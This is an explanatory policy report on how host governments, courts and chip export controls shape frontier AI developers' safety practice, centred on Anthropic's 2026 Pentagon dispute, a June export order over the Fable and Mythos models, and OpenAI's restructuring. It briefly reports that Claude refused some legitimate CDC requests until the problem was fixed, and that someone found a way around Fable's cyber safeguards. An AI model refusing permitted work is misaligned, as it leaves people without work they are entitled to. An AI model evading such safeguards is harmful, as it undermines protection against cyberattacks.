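# Does the Choice of Country and Legal Regime Affect AI Safety?

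## What choosing a jurisdiction means for an AI developer

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each of these frontier developers answers primarily to its host state, the country where it is legally registered and headquartered. Governments treat such companies differently, which raises the question of whether the same developer, with the same staff and intentions, would build safer AI under a different government. "Safer" here refers to the safety outcome, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm from a system, whether through accident, misuse, theft or loss of human control.

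Choosing a jurisdiction is complicated for a frontier AI developer because it operates in many places. It may be registered in one country, have its executives in another, and run its computers on a different continent. Each of these locations gives some government a different kind of power over it.

### The parts of a developer's location

A company comes into existence when it incorporates, which means registering under a jurisdiction's company law. That law determines what directors owe shareholders, whether the charter may set a purpose besides profit, and which courts hear claims that directors have breached their duties. Incorporation also gives the company a nationality, which it keeps wherever it operates, even if it has never had an employee in the place where it is registered, as is true of many companies.

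A developer's headquarters probably ties it to a country more strongly than its research staff do. An order to a company is in practice an order to a few executives. If they are in the country, its government can summon them, search their offices and prosecute them if they refuse to comply. Having research staff in a country subjects the developer to its visa rules, employment law and rules on what foreign researchers may see.

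Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, is the least mobile part of a developer's operations. The local government can inspect a data centre, refuse it a permit or cut its power. But another government may also have legal authority over the data centre through the company that runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls such operators "jurisdictional hooks". It reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated nearly half of them by investment value.

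Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. They are files, and as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out, developers can trivially move a model from one country to another. A government therefore needs only one copy on its territory to use a model, but it must reach every copy to stop people using it.

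A government's remaining sources of power over a developer are the developer's funding and customers. A country where the developer lists its shares can require disclosures to investors and punish false ones, and many governments can review or veto foreign investment in sensitive companies. A government can also threaten to close its market to the developer. The strength of that threat is roughly proportional to the developer's sales there, so a country with a large market has much more of this power than one with a small market.

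### On what grounds a state claims authority

The standard American summary of the international rules on jurisdiction is the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law. Drawing on it, the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* distinguishes between a state's authority to make rules for someone, to apply them in court, and to enforce them. To make rules, a state needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it wants to regulate. Lawyers recognise six traditional connections, of which territory, effects and nationality matter most for an AI developer.

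The territorial ground lets a state make rules for persons, property and conduct inside its borders, including a data centre. The effects ground extends this to conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect inside those borders, according to definitions reprinted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, part of an open law casebook. This can include a chatbot that a foreign company offers to local users. The nationality ground lets a state make rules for what its nationals, including corporations, do abroad. The protective principle covers foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens the state's security. H2O's *United States v. Campbell* lists espionage among its examples, so the principle might cover the theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service.

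Several states can validly claim jurisdiction over the same developer at once, and this has become more common. The International Law Commission's *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) lists the growing number of multinational corporations as one reason states now often make rules for people and acts outside their territory.

A valid legal claim does not by itself give a government control, though. Richardson and colleagues argue that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Police from one country cannot simply raid an office in another, so a government with a valid claim but nothing of the developer's within its reach has to bargain. Even the United States, which makes unusually broad claims, instructs its export-control officers abroad to act consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible", according to the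 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

### US export control and emergency powers

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, or to give foreigners access to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export controls on civilian and dual-use items.

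A company first checks whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Everything in the United States is, as is every US-origin item anywhere in the world, with exceptions such as published information. Foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR if they contain enough controlled US content (generally more than 25% of their value, or 10% for the most restricted destinations) or are the direct product of certain US technology. If the item is covered, the company then checks whether it needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Most items subject to the EAR can be exported without a licence. The agency can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it.

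A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if the company only showed them a document or had a conversation with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) exempt permanent residents of the United States and certain protected persons, such as refugees. For everyone else, the employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, and an approved employer normally reports every year on the person's visa and job. At a developer with many foreign researchers, a new licence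 requirement could therefore determine who may attend which meetings.

How far these export controls apply to AI models is not fully settled. As of April 2026, the regulations still contained a rule on model weights, which covered even weights produced abroad if the developer trained them on certain controlled hardware. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this rule came from a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing. It is also unclear whether a foreign customer who only sends questions to a model over the internet receives an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Officials took the opposite view in the June 2026 order that led the US developer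 Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all users.

The other broad federal power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). *International Emergency Economic Powers*, in the United States Code, requires the President to first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat originating wholly or substantially outside the country. The President may then block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The "any interest" wording is important for a developer because a foreign landlord or shareholder may be enough to bring a transaction within the Act. The Act exempts information and informational materials, and a developer would surely argue that this includes a model's answers, but the exemption does not cover certain exports that the government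 controls on other grounds.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The ruling probably does little to protect a developer from a prohibition under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) recounts that the Court contrasted tariffs with the Act's other powers, which it thought suited to sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Those domestic actors would include a frontier AI developer with customers abroad.

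### One developer, seven governments

A hypothetical AI developer is registered in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. It trains its models in Texas and Abu Dhabi, has a research office in London and sells to customers in the European Union. The table lists the main powers each government could use, assuming it has passed the necessary laws.

| Government | Tie to the developer | Could demand | Could block | Could punish with |
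|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nationality, headquarters, Texas site, US-origin technology | Records, testimony, licence applications | Transfers of controlled technology to Abu Dhabi, London or foreign staff; in an emergency, dealings with a foreign interest | Fines; prison for wilful violations |
| Delaware | Incorporation | Corporate filings; records for shareholders with a right to them | Mergers or charter changes that breach company law | Damages against directors; loss of registration |
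| California | Headquarters and staff | Safety documents, incident reports, employment records | Unlawful conduct within the state | Civil penalties; damages in lawsuits |
| Texas | Data centre | Information on the site and its power use | Building permits, grid connection | Fines; closure of the site |
| Abu Dhabi and the United Arab Emirates | Data centre | Entry to the site; possibly data held there | Power, staff visas, removal of equipment | Fines; seizure of chips or of weights stored there |
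| United Kingdom | Research office and staff | Information from the office | Work visas; unlawful research in Britain | Fines; prosecution of staff or the company |
| European Union | Customers | Technical documentation on models | Sale and use in the EU | Fines; loss of the market |

The table has a row for the EU, even though the developer has no office there, because the EU's AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are established, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Opening an EU office could bring more of the developer's activity under the Act. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), one of the Act's provisions applies based on where people use a system, regardless of where it was built, so if the London researchers moved to Paris, their everyday use of the company's own unreleased models might also be covered.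 In Britain, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a steady expansion of companies' criminal liability for conduct abroad, in areas such as fraud, bribery and money laundering. The paper's prediction that this expansion will extend to crimes involving AI agents is plausible but uncertain.

Abu Dhabi is the hardest case. The Emirates have jurisdiction over the building, while the United States has jurisdiction over the company and probably the chips, since US-origin items remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) abroad. If the two governments give contradictory orders, obeying one is no defence against the other. The EAR state that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from US law, nor does complying with the EAR excuse anyone from foreign law.

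Suppose the developer tries to improve its situation by moving one part of the company. Registering in Dublin instead of Delaware would change its nationality and the company law that applies to it, but the US federal government would keep all its powers over the San Francisco office and the Texas site. Opening a larger London office would give Britain more power over the developer without reducing Washington's. Most moves that a developer could make quickly would likewise add a government with power over it without removing any.

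A company that wants lighter rules can still benefit from moving only one part of its operations. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a firm's location or structure so that a lighter rule applies to it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a firm could process copyrighted works outside the EU and use an ambiguity in EU copyright law to limit how far the AI Act applies, although the resulting model may still affect the EU market. Regulatory competition means governments setting their rules to attract or keep firms. Either can occur without the other, because a firm may exploit a gap that no government intended, and a government may loosen its rules to attract firms that would never have come.

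### Three questions that people run together

The choice of jurisdiction raises three separate questions. The first is whether location affects safety, which is a question of cause and effect. The second is whether a developer can choose its location, which depends on chips, staff, money and permission to leave. The third is whether anyone should choose a location for the sake of safety. That is a matter of judgement, and it depends partly on who would make the choice and what influence the developer would lose at home by leaving.

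Evidence that a country has better AI law does not by itself show that developers should move there. Location might matter a great deal while no frontier developer is able to move, in which case it makes sense to work on the law of the countries where developers already are. Or moving might be easy but achieve little, because US export rules and EU market rules would still bind the developer. And even if a developer could move to a country whose rules would make it more careful, its old government might be left listening only to less careful rivals. The case for relocation needs separate evidence on each of these points.

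### Why practice has to stand in for outcomes

Nobody can run the experiment in the opening question, which would put the same developer under two governments. We can compare real developers in different countries instead, but there are few of them and the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident each year and another has a 1% chance. The first would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 90% for the second, so an observer would learn almost nothing from an accident-free decade about which developer was more dangerous.

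Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, since these are more frequent, but companies and governments decide which ones become public. A country that requires developers to report their failures will appear to have more of them than a country that does not.

For these reasons, most evidence on the subject concerns safety practice, meaning what a developer does to reduce harm: the tests it runs, the safeguards it publishes and the security around its weights. Practice can be observed sooner than outcomes, and a government can influence it directly. It is a reasonable proxy for outcomes if developers do what they promise in their documents and if the practices actually reduce harm, which remains uncertain for many of them.

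It also has a bias that affects comparisons between countries. Outsiders mostly see the practices that developers publish, and good security is partly secret by design. If a government requires developers to publish their safety plans, they will score better on any index of published plans, even if their practices haven't changed.

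## What a host government can make a developer do

A host government can change how a developer behaves without a law about AI. It can attach terms to a contract, threaten to cut a company off from public business, or send a letter to a single firm. In 2026 the US government pushed the safety practice of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, in opposite directions within four months. Early in the year it demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on military use, and in June it ordered restrictions that took two Anthropic models offline because officials doubted their safeguards.

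### The dispute over military use

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier when the dispute began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

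Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. The first argument is an ordinary safety claim, in which a manufacturer warns that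 its product may fail at a task, while the second is about misuse by the customer. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations, which is not an unusual view. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

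Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even non-military work. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

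### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under one of the statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

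The final rulings diverged as well. On 27 August Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before acting. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had also backed away from their main technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the Pentagon was already running, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic while portraying it as a saboteur. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor but struck down the wider penalties.

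On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, but the D.C. Circuit was applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

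The government also had evidence that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, although Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail soldiers in combat. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

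Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, which suggest subversion and deceit, and thought the law was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

Developers prevent misuse partly by training models to decline certain requests. Under the majority's reading, this safety measure can now be part of the grounds for designating an American company a supply-chain risk if officials want those requests answered. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* makes a similar point about domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

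The government has a safety argument too, because people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, and perhaps to keep Claude out of its contractors' military systems, but it does not justify barring contractors from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills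 Kramer is more cautious in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It calls such requests a long shot in general but thinks that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve the odds here.

Judge Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures, but the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have no duty to remove them until a contracting officer instructs them to in writing.

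Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the pressure, and it turned down British and Austrian offers and stayed in the United States. This may cost it a lot, since the company gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But a funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so it could afford losses that might ruin a smaller firm.

The effect on other developers could be larger. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If this deters developers, they will never propose some safeguards, and outsiders will have no way of counting those.

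### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

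The government acted after learning of a technique for getting around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Most of what is public about its reasoning comes from Anthropic, the company it was restricting. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

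Anthropic also objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product. It later tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and weaker models of its own, and reported that they could do what Fable had done in the demonstration. The government left those models on the market, so if Anthropic's tests were sound, the shutdown made very little capability unavailable.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advises companies to check whether foreign staff could reach the models, even indirectly through internal tools, because such use might count as a deemed export. The firm does not identify the legal provision behind the directive. The provision that fits best is probably the Bureau of Industry and Security's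 power to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter.

The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that using a model remotely counts as an export, given the Bureau's earlier opinions on cloud software. A customer sued over the shutdown, but the controls lasted only 18 days, and courts usually take much longer to settle a new question.

An export control was also an odd way to address the stated problem, because the directive restricted only foreigners and an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily. It led to a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A developer that verified passports could have kept serving every American customer, including any who knew how to get around the safeguards.

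The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that he was lifting the controls because the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. His department reserved the right to reimpose them.

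According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

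A host government therefore obtained changes in safety practice in under three weeks. The most valuable is probably early access, which lets testers find problems before the public has the model. But some of this was already happening. Anthropic had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and those agencies had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as work to "analyze and approve" Fable, in a post that Gokkoyun (2026) quotes. No federal statute required developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the government had in effect required a licence for one company's product.

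The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Officials need no legal authority to make a request, and a company can refuse it. But a developer that knows officials can restrict a model by letter has a strong reason to agree, and if it agrees, a court has no order to review.

### How Delaware and California bargained with OpenAI

The federal government had power over Anthropic because the company and its staff are in the United States. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows how officials can use a company's place of incorporation.

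OpenAI began as a non-profit registered in Delaware and based in California. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect their assets. So when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), it needed to satisfy Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Its original plan would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices, and in October both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose a revised plan.

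Several of these conditions concern safety directly. On safety and security matters, the new company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not on the company's. Jennings is entitled to advance notice of major governance changes, and Bonta obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

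A company probably would not agree to the rule about shareholders without outside pressure. The attorneys general could demand it because OpenAI wanted something from them and charity law gave them a recognised ground for refusing. Those circumstances are rare. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it did not grow out of a charity, so Delaware has no comparable power over it. How well the conditions work also depends on the people who apply them. The two OpenAI boards overlapped heavily at the start, and a committee's power to stop a release has little effect if its members are reluctant to use it.

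### Safety measure or punishment?

The June order would look reassuring if Fable had been giving thousands of people a working method for attacking power grids, because the government could stop worldwide access within hours. The EU could have ordered Fable off its own market, but it had no similar power over the company's headquarters and staff. The ability to stop a dangerous model worldwide is the best argument that a strong host state improves safety, and Anthropic accepts that governments should have some power of this kind.

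But the administration that used this power in June had spent the spring defending penalties against the same company, and a judge later found those penalties to be retaliation. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports disagreement about the motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme national-security hawks. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting its product as a munition.

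The June order was more likely a clumsy safety measure than a punishment. It came from a different department, it followed a report by researchers at Amazon, and it ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. But the government took no action against comparable models. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the full text of the government's reasons.

Girnus's remark points to a problem that would exist even if every official acted in good faith. A developer that publishes frank warnings about its model gives the government grounds for an order against it, and might have avoided attention by keeping quiet. Companies will learn to disclose less about their models' risks if governments act mainly on those disclosures.

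A better legal process could make the two uses easier to tell apart, for example by requiring the government to name the dangerous capability or failed safeguard and to apply the same test to every developer. Under that rule, officials in June would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or explain why it was different. The Pentagon's complaint would have fitted the test poorly, because it was about a developer refusing a contract term rather than a model's capabilities or safeguards.

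The government should also have to write down its reasons when it acts. The late memorandum was an important part of Judge Lin's reasoning against the government. An official who wants to punish a company can still invent a technical reason, but inventing a convincing one is harder if it must be given before the action and experts can check it.

A model can do damage while lawyers argue, which is a fair reason not to require a hearing before an emergency order, but not a reason to refuse one soon afterwards. The later hearing that the D.C. Circuit accepted in the Pentagon case was a chance for Anthropic to send its objections to Hegseth, who had made the decision and who rejected them on 3 June. The court ruled almost seven months after the company received notice. An independent panel with technical staff could review an emergency order within a week or two, and the order could lapse unless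 the panel renewed it.

Such a process would need new legislation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the export regulations, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. New procedures would also need consequences for skipping a step, such as voiding the order, to give officials more reason to follow them. The 2018 supply-chain law already required advance notice in ordinary cases, but the D.C. Circuit treated any failure to give notice as harmless because Anthropic had later made its case and lost.

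A host state's officials can pressure a developer, but its courts can protect the developer from them. Anthropic won a permanent injunction against the US government within six months of being blacklisted. In a country without independent judges, it could only have given in or tried to leave.

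## How chips and data centres tie development to particular countries

Anthropic had to obey the June order because it is an American company. Chips and data centres also give the United States power over foreign developers, including some with no office or customers there. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and most AI compute is in the United States.

### Why training is hard to move

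Training a large model takes thousands of chips working as a single machine. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes the power and cooling such a machine needs. It can draw hundreds of megawatts, in rapid surges that strain the local grid. Air cannot cool a rack of chips that draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, as many now do, so the operator has to install liquid cooling, which may require a water permit. Companies can install chips much faster than utilities can build substations, so a country can end up with chips it cannot run.

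Cruzes ranks training as the least portable kind of AI work, because the chips must constantly exchange results and so cannot sit far apart. Answering users' requests is easier to move, because a company can run copies of a model in many places. The ranking is based on an engineer's judgement rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

Few places can host such work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of research, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States. About 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

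The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. Smuggling also makes the total harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). The gap between those two figures is nearly 8% of the world's AI compute, based on the total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

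Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A developer can therefore start training in another country by leasing a data centre there, if a large enough one already exists. American companies usually build these sites. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Where the United States can refuse supply

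A chip passes through several companies before a developer can train on it, and the US government can intervene at each stage.

The United States can most easily restrict access to AI chips at the design stage. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. All three need a US licence to ship advanced chips to a restricted buyer. The main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A developer outside China that lost access to American chips could hardly make up the difference by buying from Huawei.

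A government could respond by building its own chip industry, but it would need the machines that make chips. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened controls on those machines, including some made outside the United States. Losing access to these machines has little immediate effect on an AI developer, but it can keep the developer's country dependent on imported chips for a long time.

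Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. US rules apply there too. A January 2025 rule requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. A factory can overcome this presumption if, for example, the US government has approved the chip's designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and that designers headquartered in Israel can no longer qualify without individual approval. A Taiwanese factory could therefore need US permission to deliver a chip to a developer that designed it in an unfavoured country.

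The US government can give orders to American cloud and data-centre operators abroad. It cannot repossess chips from a foreign operator, but it can restrict how the operator uses them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator can now need a new US authorisation for chips already installed abroad if it starts renting them to certain customers.

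Refusing to supply chips takes longer to have an effect than switching off a model, because the developer still has its old chips. But Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, after a year and a half without purchases, the developer would be competing with rivals who were adding capacity four times as fast as when the ban began.

### US chip rules from January 2025 to November 2026

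The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured countries and approved data-centre operators. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule would have given buyers and countries access to large clusters of chips and the best American models if they accepted certain safety and security measures. It would also have barred some approved operators from holding more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a group of favoured countries.

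The rule came closer than any other US chip policy to making a country's access to chips depend on how securely it would host AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether it would have improved security in the countries that wanted chips.

Policy towards China then loosened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. They now consider each application separately. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to American customers, and its exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. Buyers in China must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote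 use, and a third party must test shipments before they leave the United States. These conditions protect American supply and limit military use, but leave buyers free to decide how they test their models and guard their weights.

The rules on Chinese companies abroad went in the opposite direction. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau said that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let such subsidiaries buy the chips without a licence, although Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap.

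The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the renting of computing power, which had still been possible. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is low, equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to an estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

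The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipment, so an American cloud company can now equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its unenforced control on model weights.

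The part about renting may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from the Bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing, and that the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Bureau now claims that its older rules already covered data centres used mainly by Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable.

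### How much "sovereign" compute is sovereign

Many governments pay for data centres at home to avoid depending on foreigners. Richardson and colleagues' review of 775 projects outside the United States is the best available check on whether this works. The researchers asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, used ordinary searches where the answer was unclear, and reviewed the results by hand. They found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They then recorded who operated each project, counting cloud providers as operators.

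| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these are mostly expensive and account for about 75% of the value where the operator is known. If owners, funders and hardware suppliers are also counted, American companies were involved in 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment.

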